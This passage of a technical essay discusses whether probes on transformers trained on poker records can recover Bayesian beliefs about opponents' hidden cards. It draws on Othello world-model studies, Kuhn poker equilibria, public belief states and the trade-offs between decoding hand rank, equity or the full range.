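# Comparing a network's internal representations with Bayesian beliefs in games of hidden information

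## Hidden cards, beliefs and probes

In a game of hidden information, at least one player does not know some of the facts that affect the outcome. Poker is the standard example because each player sees cards that the others do not, whereas in chess both players see the whole board. A poker player cannot know the opponent's cards, but can use probability theory and game theory to estimate how likely each possible hand is, given the visible cards and the betting so far.

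The same gap exists for a neural network that processes poker hands. The network performs a long series of arithmetic steps using constants set by training on examples, and anyone with a copy of it can read every intermediate number. Researchers have begun to check whether those numbers contain the probabilities that theory prescribes. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tried this with a transformer trained on poker records, using a method from earlier experiments on the board game Othello.

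### A hand of Hold'em

In Texas Hold'em, the dealer gives each player two private cards. Two players post small forced bets, so that there is something to win, and a first round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with more betting after each stage. The shared cards are called the board. On their turn, a player can fold, which gives up the hand and any chips they have put in the pot; check, which stays in without adding chips when there is no bet to match; call, which matches the current bet; or bet or raise, which increases the amount the others must match to stay in. If all players but one fold, the remaining player takes the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise, the remaining players turn over their cards at the showdown, and the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and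 the five shared cards wins.

Three quantities describe a player's situation, and one example illustrates all three. Suppose a player holds the 8 and 7 of hearts against a single opponent, and the board after the turn shows the king and 9 of hearts, the 4 of clubs and the 2 of spades. *Hand rank* is the category of the player's best five cards, from high card (the lowest) to straight flush (the highest). It depends only on the player's own cards and the board. Here it is high card, and any heart on the river would make it a flush.

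A hand's *equity* is the share of the pot it would win if nobody folded and the dealer turned up all the remaining cards, averaged over those cards and the hands the opponent might hold. The player needs a heart to beat the king and queen of spades, which make a pair of kings. Nine of the 44 unseen cards are hearts, so equity against that hand is 9/44, about 20%. The player is already ahead of the 6 and 5 of spades and loses to only seven river cards, so equity against that hand is 37/44, or 84%.

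The player's equity depends on the opponent's *range*, the probability distribution over the private hands the opponent could have. A full range on this board covers 1,035 two-card combinations. If, for simplicity, the range contains only the two hands above, each with probability one half, the player's equity is 52%. Hand rank does not depend on the range, and this difference matters when choosing what to look for inside a network.

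### From a bet to a belief

Now the opponent bets. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hidden hand *c* after an observed action *a*:

P(c | a) = P(a | c) × P(c) / Σ P(a | c′) × P(c′)

P(c) is the probability of hand c before the action. P(a | c) is how often the opponent takes action a when holding hand c, which is part of the opponent's strategy. The sum covers every hand the opponent could hold and makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

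Suppose the opponent bets 80% of the time with the pair of kings and 20% of the time with the 6 and 5, as a bluff. After a bet, the probability of the kings rises from 50% to 80%, and the player's equity falls from 52% to 33%, although no new card has appeared. If the opponent bet both hands every time, the bet would carry no information and the range would not change. The belief therefore depends on the opponent's strategy as well as the cards.

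In real play that strategy is hard to determine. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that beat professional players at two-player no-limit Hold'em. The researchers explain that the right decision depends on the distribution over the opponent's private cards, which past actions reveal, but that what those actions reveal depends on what the opponent has inferred about one's own cards. The program updated its own range after each of its actions by applying Bayes' rule to the strategy it had just computed. After each new public card, it set the probability of any hand containing that card to zero.

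A range is a special case of a more general object, the *belief state*: a probability distribution over the hidden facts of a game, given everything a player has observed. The idea comes from the study of partially observable Markov decision processes, problems in which an agent acts repeatedly in a world whose state it cannot see directly. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write the belief after a history *h* of actions and observations as b(s) = p(s | h), for every possible state *s*. When the agent takes action *a* and sees a new observation *o*, the belief changes as follows:

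b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum, over all the old states, carries the old belief forward through T, the probabilities with which one state leads to another. The factor O then weights each new state by how probable it makes the observation, and a final rescaling brings the total back to one. (With continuous states an integral replaces the sum.)

The belief state is an attractive thing to look for in a network because it is a *sufficient statistic*, a function of the history that keeps everything about the past that matters for the future. In a Markov process, what happens next depends on the past only through the present state, so once an agent has the probability of each present state, the rest of the history adds nothing to any forecast. Two players with different histories but the same belief therefore expect the same reward from each action, and the same action is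 best for both. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits the use of belief states as sufficient statistics to work by Åström in 1965.

In poker, this requires the state to include the public facts, such as the pot and whose turn it is. The opponents' strategies must also be fixed and known, because they help determine how the game moves from one state to the next. If an opponent's strategy is uncertain, it becomes another hidden fact to hold a belief about.

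A player with the belief state needs no other information, but a good player may not have it, because the full history is sufficient too. This matters for transformers, which can consult the whole history at every step and so never have to compress it.

### Activations and probes

A transformer, the design behind current language models, reads a sequence of *tokens*, symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In a poker record, a token might stand for a card, a player or a bet. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which a series of *layers* then revises. In each layer, one component (attention) brings in information from earlier positions, and another processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector at that position, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a final step converts the sum into probabilities for the next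 token. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

An *activation* here is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one position. Its entries are unlabeled, so to find out whether it contains, say, the player's hand rank, researchers fit a *probe*, a small separate model that takes the activation as input and predicts the chosen quantity. They run the trained network over many games without changing it, store the activations, and pair each one with the correct answer. They then fit the probe on some of the games and test it on the rest.

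A linear probe computes only weighted sums of the numbers in the activation. It learns one direction in activation space for each possible answer and picks the answer whose direction best matches the activation. A nonlinear probe, typically a small network with one intermediate layer, can also respond to combinations of features, such as one being present while another is absent.

That extra power can make a probe's success misleading. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes the extreme case, in which a strong enough probe extracts the raw moves from the activations and computes the board from them. The probe would score well even if the network did not represent the board. A linear probe can do far less computation of its own. But a linear probe may fail only because it was trained to predict the wrong quantity, as the Othello experiments later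 showed.

### The Othello experiments

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. On each move, a player places a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A move can flip discs far from the new disc, so working out the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the moves, encoded as 60 possible tokens, and not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing particular games could not explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

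They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than the roughly 27% they had on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network, but were still wrong about 25% of the time on the untrained one. This gap is evidence against the worry that the nonlinear probes were working out the board themselves instead of reading it from the network.

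A probe alone shows only that information is present. Editing the activations gave stronger evidence, because it showed that the network's output depended on that information. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors per case fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

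A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* why the linear probes had failed. The network predicts moves for both sides, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the other player. Black and white swap these roles every turn, so no fixed direction corresponds to a colour. With the labels *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, whereas the black-and-white version had reached only 75%. Editing also became simpler, because adding the probe's direction to the residual stream changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the earlier, more elaborate procedure.

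However, Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game onward, the network sometimes arrived at the correct legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. They suggest that late positions allow shortcuts that don't require the whole board.

Two re-examinations in 2025 reached different conclusions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models trained on the same task all predicted the next move almost perfectly, and that the board features extracted from them aligned closely across models. The original result therefore seems less likely to be peculiar to one network.

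Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what networks trained on Othello rely on when they learn a new task. They gave every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and trained the network further on a small sample of these labels. If the network relied on the board to generalise, it should have predicted the same label for any two move sequences that led to the same board. The transformer scored 0.703 on this test after training on Othello and 0.708 without that training. In a separate test, a network they fine-tuned to output the board often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right, which they described as recovering "enough of" the board.

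These results are compatible. The edits establish that board information drives the next-move prediction, and Vafa and colleagues found that it does little else. Their finding limits what we can conclude from a good probe score. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) go further in *From States to Dynamics*, warning that legal play and board decoding can both be close to perfect in a network that has probably memorised statistics of its training sequences. A poker network could likewise contain just enough information about the opponent's cards to predict the next bet.

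### What changes with poker

All of these experiments were easy to score because the moves and rules of Othello determine a unique board at every step, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) states formally. A short program can therefore produce the right answer for every square, and a perfect probe scores 100%.

A poker record as one player sees it gives only a probability distribution over the opponent's possible hands, which limits how often a probe can name the actual hand. In the example above, the opponent holds the pair of kings with probability 80% after the bet, so even perfect reasoning from the record alone would name the right hand only 80% of the time in that spot. A probe that scored 80% there would have reached the limit, and a score of 95% should make a researcher suspect that the hidden cards had leaked into the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*,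 calls this limit the ceiling and argues that a probe score means little unless one knows both the ceiling and the floor, which is the score already available from simple parts of the input.

There is also no longer a single correct answer, because the beliefs computed from a game record depend on the strategy assumed for the opponent. A network may match the beliefs computed under one assumption but not another. Editing the network's internal representation is a less clear test than it was in Othello, where changing the board changes which moves are legal. In poker, the legal actions are the same whatever the opponent holds, so changing a belief can only shift how often the network predicts a call or a fold, and the rules do not specify by how much.

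A network's activations can also agree with the theory in many ways without the network having learned a belief about the opponent's cards. Hand rank follows from the visible cards alone. Equity depends on the opponent's range, but a probe could predict much of it from the player's own cards and the board, since strong hands tend to do well against most holdings. If the range decoded from the activations shifted by the right amount after each bet, that would be stronger evidence of a learned belief, because it would be much harder to get by accident.

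## Computing the belief that theory prescribes

Before comparing a network with the theory, a researcher has to work out what the theory says. For a whole hand of play, that means applying Bayes' rule once for each action the opponent took:

P(c | h) ∝ P(c) × σ(a₁ | c, h₁) × σ(a₂ | c, h₂) × …

Here *c* is a possible hidden hand, *h* is the record so far, a₁, a₂, … are the opponent's actions in order, and h₁, h₂, … are the public records just before them. The opponent's strategy σ gives the probability of each action with each hand. P(c) comes from the deck alone, since every hand consistent with the visible cards is equally likely. The player's own actions add no factor because the player chose them without seeing *c*. They matter only as part of the situation the opponent faced.

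Dropping the σ factors leaves the *card-only posterior*, which ignores what the opponent did. Keeping them gives the *strategy-aware posterior*.

### Kuhn poker

Hold'em is too large to work by hand. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn completely solved a three-card game that is small enough to work by hand and still contains the main complications.

The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 checks or bets one chip. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 checks or bets one chip. If player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls. If neither player folds, the higher card wins at the showdown.

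The equilibrium strategies are as follows, where each entry is the probability of betting or calling with that card:

| Situation | J | Q | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opens: bet | a | 0 | 3a |
| Player 1 has checked and faces a bet: call | 0 | 1/3 + a | 1 |
| Player 2 faces a check: bet | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 faces a bet: call | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Every value of *a* from 0 to 1/3 gives an equilibrium in which player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

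Player 1 bets K three times as often as J because this ratio makes calling and folding equally good for a player 2 who holds Q. Player 2 pays one chip to call and can win a pot of three, so the two choices are equal when the bettor holds J exactly one time in four. If J made up more than a quarter of these bets, player 2 would always call with Q and the bluffs would lose money. If it made up less, player 2 would always fold Q, and player 1 should then bluff with every J. Player 2 calls with Q one time in three, which makes bluffing with J exactly as good for player 1 as checking.

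Now take the position of a player 2 who holds Q. The card-only posterior is 1/2 for J and 1/2 for K, and it stays there whatever player 1 does. The strategy-aware posterior after a bet is

P(J | bet) = a / (a + 3a) = 1/4

and after a check it is

P(J | check) = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − 3a)) = (1 − a) / (2 − 4a)

The value of *a* cancels out after a bet but not after a check. The last column of the table below shows, in bits, how much seeing player 1's action reduces player 2's uncertainty on average. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

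| a | Chance that player 1 bets | P(J) after a bet | P(J) after a check | Information in the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no answer | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.09 bits |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.46 bits |

### Actions carry information

At a = 1/3, player 1 always bets K, so a player 2 who holds Q and sees a check knows that player 1 holds J. The card-only posterior for J is still 50%. At a = 0, player 1 checks with every card, so a check gives no information about which one they hold. If a researcher generated training games from that equilibrium, player 2's beliefs could not distinguish a network that uses the betting from one that ignores it, because the posteriors with and without the betting are the same in every position that arises.

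Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Their program samples possible hands from its current belief and keeps those that would have led the partner to choose the observed action. This cut the uncertainty about the hidden cards by around 40% compared with beliefs based only on card counts and the literal content of the hints. Some of the conventions behind this reduction are easy to interpret. For example, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the recipient's newest card was safe to play, and the recipient played it next in over 80% of cases.

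The Hanabi figure does not apply to poker, because poker players try to hide their cards, whereas Hanabi partners want their actions to be informative. In Kuhn poker, the first action removes between 0% and 46% of player 2's uncertainty, depending on the equilibrium.

### Equilibria can disagree about beliefs

All the strategies in the family are equally good for player 1 against an equilibrium opponent, so game theory alone gives no reason to prefer one value of *a*. The belief after a check depends on *a*, so a researcher who writes "the equilibrium belief" there has chosen a value and may not have noticed.

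Solvers, the programs that compute equilibria, also return just one of the possible equilibria. Leal (2026), in *The Curvature Shadow*, ran a solver called Regularized Nash Dynamics on Kuhn poker and found that it settled at a = 0.180, while the most randomised equilibrium, with the highest average entropy, has a = 0.201. Both are exact equilibria. When the strength of the regularisation, which pulls the solver toward random play, was varied, the stable results ranged from 0.179 to 0.189. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which concerns programs that exploit weak play, uses a = 1/3 as its reference equilibrium and calls this a canonical choice. For a player 2 who holds Q and sees a check, the probability of J is 0.64 with Leal's solver, 0.67 in the most randomised equilibrium and 1 in *AlphaExploitem*. If a probe decoded 0.65, whether the network's belief counted as correct would depend on which equilibrium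 the researcher had adopted.

The family also depends on the bet being equal to the ante. Kuhn solved versions of the game in which they differ. When the bet is slightly smaller than the ante, player 1 always bets K, so if player 2 holds Q and sees a check, player 1 must hold J. When the bet is slightly larger, player 1 never opens with a bet, so a check gives player 2 no information. The prescribed belief that player 1 holds J therefore drops from 1 to 0.5 as the bet passes the ante, and a small error in stating the rules could make the reference belief wrong.

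Some beliefs in the game are unambiguous. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy, so a player 1 who checks Q and then faces a bet should assign J a probability of 1/4 in every equilibrium. Player 2's belief after a bet is also fixed whenever *a* is above zero. Researchers can look for such positions before running any probe and use them for a clean comparison with equilibrium theory.

### Actions the strategy never takes

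When a = 0, player 1 never bets, so the formula for player 2's belief after a bet gives 0/0. The position after a bet is then *off the path of play*. Player 2's belief there still matters in theory, because it affects how player 2 would respond to a bet, and that response is part of the reason player 1 checks.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, dealt with this by making beliefs part of the solution. Their sequential equilibrium specifies a belief for every decision, including those the strategies never reach, and requires each action to be optimal given that belief. The beliefs must also fit the strategies. At decisions the strategies reach, the beliefs come from Bayes' rule (Kreps and Ramey, 1987, *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*). At the others, they are limits of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for nearby strategies that take every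 action with positive probability.

To apply the rule to Kuhn poker, suppose that player 1 bets J, Q and K by mistake with tiny probabilities *x*, *y* and *z*. A player 2 who holds Q and sees a bet should then assign probability *x*/(*x* + *z*) to player 1 holding J. Shrinking all three mistakes in proportion leaves that number unchanged, so the limit depends on the ratio of *x* to *z*, and the rule alone allows any belief from 0 to 1. The belief must also make player 2's strategy optimal. For *a* = 0 to be an equilibrium, player 2 has to call with Q one time in three. If player 2 called less often, player 1 would start bluffing, and if player 2 called more often, player 1 would start betting K. Player 2 will only mix in this way if calling and folding are equally good, which requires a belief of 1/4.

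*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Kuhn Poker* (Loriente and Diez, 2023) also arrives at 1/4. It uses a weaker solution concept, which leaves the beliefs of a player 2 with J or K free, since J folds and K calls whatever that player believes. The limit rule constrains these beliefs. If a player 2 with K would be certain that the bet came from J, then *y* is negligible next to *x*, and a player 2 with J would have to be certain that it came from K.

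This matters in practice because recorded games often leave the path of the reference strategy. When people make bets that a solver never makes, the solver's strategy gives no posterior for the rest of the hand. Mixing a small amount of random play into the strategy fixes this, but the resulting belief depends on how often each card is assumed to lead to a mistaken bet. If mistakes were equally likely with every card, the belief after a bet would be 1/2, which is the card-only posterior, whereas the equilibrium requires 1/4.

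### Public belief states

The posteriors above are for a player who has seen their own card. Many poker programs instead use the beliefs of an observer who has seen only the public events. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example from Kuhn poker in which player 1 always checks J and Q, and checks K two-thirds of the time. After a check, the public probabilities for player 1's card are 0.375 for J, 0.375 for Q and 0.25 for K. If player 2 holds Q, they rule out that card and rescale the other probabilities to 0.6 for J and 0.4 for K. Player 1's strategy is not an equilibrium, since it bets K but never bluffs, but Bayes' rule works for any known strategy. The check also changes the public probabilities for player 2's card, although player 2 has not acted. The probability that player 2 holds K rises from 1/3 to 0.375, because player 1 is now less likely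 to have it.

The *public belief state* consists of the public events and the probability distributions over every player's private cards. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues explain it with a thought experiment in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020). Two players each receive one of 52 cards, but only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every possible card. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities announced for the card the player actually holds. Both players can now use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities for both cards, including their own. The public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, fully describe the position, and both players know all of them. Brown and colleagues point out that this game is strategically identical to the ordinary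 one, provided all players know each other's strategies.

The construction solves a problem with looking ahead. A chess program can search a few moves deep and then use a network to estimate how good the resulting position is. In poker, the visible cards and the betting do not determine how good a position is. Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker holds Q and calls a bet. With the same cards and betting, player 2 expects to lose one chip if the bettor holds J a quarter of the time, and to break even if the bettor holds J half the time.

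Brown and colleagues therefore gave the value network in their program, ReBeL, the full public belief state as its input. DeepStack's value network likewise takes both players' ranges, along with the pot and the board. Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack's network on randomly generated ranges and boards, whereas ReBeL generated its own training examples by playing against itself. Since these networks receive the ranges as input, decoding a range from their activations would provide little evidence about learned beliefs. Decoding is more interesting for a network that receives only cards and actions, because it would have to compute the range itself.

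DeepStack also shows that skilled play is not enough to infer that a program tracks beliefs about its opponent's hand. Between moves, it stores its own range and, instead of a range for the opponent, an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. Moravčík and colleagues prove that its own range and these limits are enough to approximate an equilibrium.

### From three cards to Hold'em

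A Hold'em player sees two cards before the flop, which leaves 50 cards and 1,225 possible hands for a single opponent. The number falls to 1,081 after the flop, 1,035 after the turn and 990 on the river. The card-only posterior gives each of these hands the same probability, but some types of hand are more likely than others. Before the flop, a player with no ace should assign a probability of 6/1,225 to the opponent having a pair of aces, and a player with one ace should assign half that. A probe could detect this card counting even if the network had learned nothing about betting.

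Updating the range after an action means multiplying the probability of each of the 1,225 remaining hands by the probability that the opponent would have acted that way with it. A computer does these multiplications easily, but the action probabilities are hard to obtain, and they change with every board, pot size and betting history.

The belief becomes unwieldy when there are several opponents. Before the flop, two opponents can hold about 1.4 million combinations of hands, and five can hold about 10¹⁵. Keeping a separate range for each of the five would take only 6,125 numbers, but separate ranges don't record how the hands depend on each other. If one opponent probably has the ace of spades, the others probably don't. Foerster and colleagues faced the same problem in Hanabi, where two players can hold 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations at the start. They stored a separate distribution for each card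 and repeatedly adjusted each one for what the others implied. The result is an approximation, and without the adjustment the distributions can contradict each other. Experiments with only one opponent avoid this problem, which is a good reason to begin with them.

### Where the strategy comes from

*Solvers* are the usual source of the opponent's strategy σ. For Kuhn poker they can compute an exact equilibrium, though the game has more than one. Two-player no-limit Hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so researchers long solved a simplified version with around 10¹⁴ and translated the result back to the full game. Moravčík and colleagues report that, against four programs of this kind, including top entrants to a 2016 competition, a tailored opponent could win over four times as much as it would if they folded every hand. A posterior computed from such a strategy is therefore not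 an equilibrium posterior, even if it is described as one. Better methods get closer to equilibrium, but a researcher who uses a solver still has to state the permitted bet sizes, the distance from equilibrium and the treatment of actions that the solver never takes.

*Known scripts* give an exact posterior, because a researcher who wrote the programs that played the training games has σ for every hand. If the games come from several different scripts, the opponent's identity is also hidden, and the correct belief depends on how much history the network receives. Suppose half the players in a Kuhn population use a = 0 and half use a = 1/3. For a player 2 who holds Q and knows nothing about the opponent, the probability of J after a check is 0.625, the same as against a single player with a = 1/6. But if the record shows that this opponent opened with a bet in an earlier hand, the opponent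 must be of the a = 1/3 type, and the probability of J after a check is 1.

For games between people, researchers have to estimate σ from play. If a log records all the private cards, including folded ones, they can count how often players took each action with each kind of hand. Logs that show only the cards revealed at showdowns give biased counts. In Kuhn poker at a = 1/3, for example, player 1 holds J in one of every four bets. Player 2 calls two-thirds of the time when player 1 has J, but only one-sixth of the time when player 1 has K, because player 2 then cannot have the king. As a result, 57% of the bets that reach a showdown come from J, and counting only those hands would wrongly suggest that most of player 1's bets are bluffs. Restricting the count to hands in which player 2 held Q brings the figure back to 25%, because player 2's decision to call then does not depend on player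 1's card.

More careful statistical methods can also fail to recover an opponent's strategy. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) examined a common method that weights a few candidate strategies by how well each explains the opponent's play. In one example, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. Three candidate strategies average to exactly that mix, but as the data accumulate, all the weight goes to one of them, which plays rock only 20% of the time. Ganzfried's alternative fits the whole strategy at once and converges to the true one if the observations are informative enough.

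Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, found a similar weakness in methods that rely on a library of strategies. In tests on a negotiation game and Leduc poker, a six-card game with one shared card, these methods did no better than assuming random play when no mixture of the library's strategies matched the opponent. Their library-free method did much better with enough data. However, they guarantee only that its model of the opponent leads to the best reply. Two strategies can have the same best reply but imply different beliefs about cards that are never revealed, so the guarantee is weaker than a probing experiment requires.

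The last option is to *train a separate network* to output the belief. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) does this for Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to list as one can list Hold'em hands. The researchers took games that the finished program had played against itself, where the true arrangement is known, and trained a network to give that arrangement the highest possible probability. On average, no prediction scores better on this objective than the true posterior, so training pushes the network toward it. Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from this network and simulates how the game would continue. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins,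 4 draws and 1 loss.

A belief network is an imperfect reference for probing because, if it disagrees with the belief decoded from another network, either could be wrong. In Hold'em, the sum over hands is small enough to compute exactly when σ is available, so a belief network is mainly worth considering for human games, where σ is missing. Even there, it would be sensible to test it first on scripted games with a known answer. For language models, another option is to read σ from the model's own action probabilities.

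### Which belief a trained network should have

The right reference depends on what the network learned from. Take a network trained to predict the next action in recorded games. For a record *h*, the best possible prediction is

P(a | h) = Σ P(c | h) × σ(a | c, h)

where the sum runs over the hidden hands of the player about to act, and σ is the strategy of the population that produced the records. P(c | h) is the posterior under that same σ. A network that combined the population's strategy with an equilibrium posterior would make worse predictions, and training would push it away from that combination. So if the network has a belief about the hidden cards, it should be the population's posterior. (It may have none. It can learn the left-hand side directly, as the shortcuts in the Othello networks suggest.)

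Suppose that the players in a Kuhn poker dataset bluff too much, betting half the time with J and always with K. After a bet, a player 2 who holds Q should assign probability 1/3 to J. A researcher who decodes 1/3 from the network and compares it with the equilibrium value of 1/4 will wrongly record an error, because 1/3 is the correct belief about these players. A player 2 who acted on that belief would do better to call every time than to fold.

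For a network trained by playing against itself, the population is the network's own past play. Sokota and colleagues note that the belief network in Ataraxos approximates the posterior for the program's own self-play strategy, whoever the actual opponent is. They randomly disabled parts of the belief network during training to help it handle positions that only very different players, such as humans, would reach. If self-play has come close to an equilibrium, the appropriate reference is that equilibrium, not a different one that a separate solver might find.

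The population's strategy is never known exactly for human games, so this reference answers the right question only approximately. How much the imprecision matters depends on the action. For common actions, the posterior changes smoothly with σ. Loriente and Diez consider a player 1 who uses a = 1/3 but bluffs slightly too often. If the bluffing rate rises from 33% to 38%, the posterior for J after a bet rises only from 0.25 to 0.28, although player 2's best reply with Q jumps from calling a third of the time to always calling. An estimated strategy can therefore be good enough for comparing beliefs even where it would be a poor guide to the best action. For rare actions, small errors in σ can change the posterior a lot, because it depends on ratios. If players bet K 3% of the time, betting J 2% of the time instead of 1% moves the posterior from 0.25 to 0.4, and it takes a lot of data to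 tell those two rates apart.

An equilibrium posterior is still the right reference for some questions, such as whether a network would hold accurate beliefs against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. It is also useful for comparison with other posteriors. In the dataset with too many bluffs, the card-only posterior after a bet is 1/2, the population posterior is 1/3 and the equilibrium posterior is 1/4, so a decoded value near one of them is evidence against the other two.

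## Choosing what to decode: hand rank, equity or the full range

Many quantities might be decodable from a network that reads poker records, but some are much more informative than others. Hand rank is the least informative because it follows from the visible cards, so it involves no uncertainty and no bet can change it. Kamel and colleagues therefore call it a deterministic target and equity a stochastic one. Decoding hand rank would show that the network combines cards into poker hands, but it would not be evidence that the network has beliefs about hidden cards. It is still a useful check, because a network that cannot distinguish a pair from a flush is unlikely to work out what an opponent's bet means.

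### What equity leaves out

Equity does depend on hidden cards. For a given hand and board, it is

equity = Σ b(h) × w(h)

where b(h) is the probability that the opponent holds hand *h*, and w(h) is the player's expected share of the pot against that hand, with a tie counting as half. The weights w(h) come from the cards alone, so betting can affect equity only through the range b.

The range used to compute the labels determines what an equity probe tests. *Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) gives an example in which a player holds the ace of diamonds and queen of clubs on a flop of 3, 4 and jack. Of the 1,081 hands an opponent could have, 628 are worse, 9 tie and 444 are better. After every possible turn and river, the player wins 540,986 of 1,070,190 cases and ties 12,617, which gives an equity of 51%. This calculation treats all opposing hands as equally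 likely, so equity, like hand rank, depends only on the cards the player can see. The paper's program, Loki, instead gave each opposing hand a weight, which rose for strong hands and fell for weak ones when the opponent raised. Only equity labels computed with weights like these can test whether a network has learned anything from the betting.

Even when equity is computed against the right range, it can stay constant while the belief changes. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium with a = 1/3, player 1 always bets K and never bets Q. A player 2 who holds J initially considers Q and K equally likely. A bet means K and a check means Q, so either action makes player 2 certain. Player 2's equity is zero before and after the action, because J loses to both cards.

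Player 2's equity depends on the betting only when player 2 holds Q. With K, for example, it is always 1. Over all deals, player 2's own card accounts for 80% of the variance in equity after player 1's first action, but only 31% of the variance in the probability that player 1 holds K. A probe that ignored the betting could therefore do well at predicting equity but not at predicting that probability.

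Different ranges can also give the same equity. In the earlier Hold'em example, a player with the 8 and 7 of hearts had 52% equity against an even mixture of the king and queen of spades and the 6 and 5 of spades. The player also has 52% equity against a range with the queen and jack of spades 64% of the time and the 6 and 5 of spades 36% of the time. The opponent has a pair of kings half the time in the first range and never in the second, which matters to a player deciding whether to bluff. On the turn, a range over 1,035 hands has 1,034 independent probabilities, and equity fixes only one combination of them.

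Designers of poker programs had a related problem when they grouped similar hands to make the game smaller. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) points out that average hand strength ignores how a hand could develop, and describes a method that compares the whole distribution of strengths over future boards. In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that groupings based on outcomes still lose useful information if they ignore how the hand developed in earlier rounds, and that adding this history improved the resulting strategies. Their work concerns a player's own hand, but it also shows that hands with similar winning chances can differ in ways that matter for play.

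### Decoding the opponent's cards

The range is the belief itself, so it is the most demanding of these targets. A researcher need not decode all 1,035 of its probabilities. It may be enough to decode a sum of some of them, such as the probability that the opponent has a king, or any pair, provided the betting changes that sum.

The training labels can be the opponent's actual cards, which are available from the simulator. As with the Stratego belief network, rewarding the probe for giving the actual hand a high probability pushes its output toward the posterior, which here is conditioned on the activation. Fitting the probe this way doesn't require specifying the opponent's strategy, but comparing the result with the theoretical posterior does.

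*IRumAI* (2026) took this approach with a network that plays Indian Rummy, a game in which players collect sets and runs of cards. It trained a linear probe on activations from 6,000 games to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held, and compared the probe with a card counter that spread probability evenly over every card not known to be elsewhere. The probe's 13 highest-ranked cards included 9.9 percentage points more of the opponent's hand. Its AUC, the chance that a card in the hand ranks above one outside it, was 3.4 points higher.

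The activations thus contain more than this card count. However, Rummy players sometimes pick up a face-up card, and everyone then knows who has it. The card counter did not use that information, so some of the gain could come from remembering pick-ups rather than inferring hidden cards from the opponent's choices.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) asks language models only for the single most likely card in a version of Kuhn poker. This is a weaker test than decoding the range because it cannot distinguish 51% confidence from 99%. Outside games, in one control in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a probe could guess the current hidden state better than chance, but the activations were a poor guide to the full posterior.

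### Why future probabilities are linear in the belief

Kamel and colleagues prove a result that makes the belief state a natural target for linear probes. Let b(s) be the probability of state *s* given the history *h*, and let F be any future event, such as a fold on the next turn. Splitting the probability of F by state gives

P(F | h) = Σ P(F | s, h) × b(s)

If the state contains everything relevant to the future, the history adds nothing once *s* is known. P(F | s, h) is then just P(F | s), which we can call v(s):

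P(F | h) = Σ v(s) × b(s)

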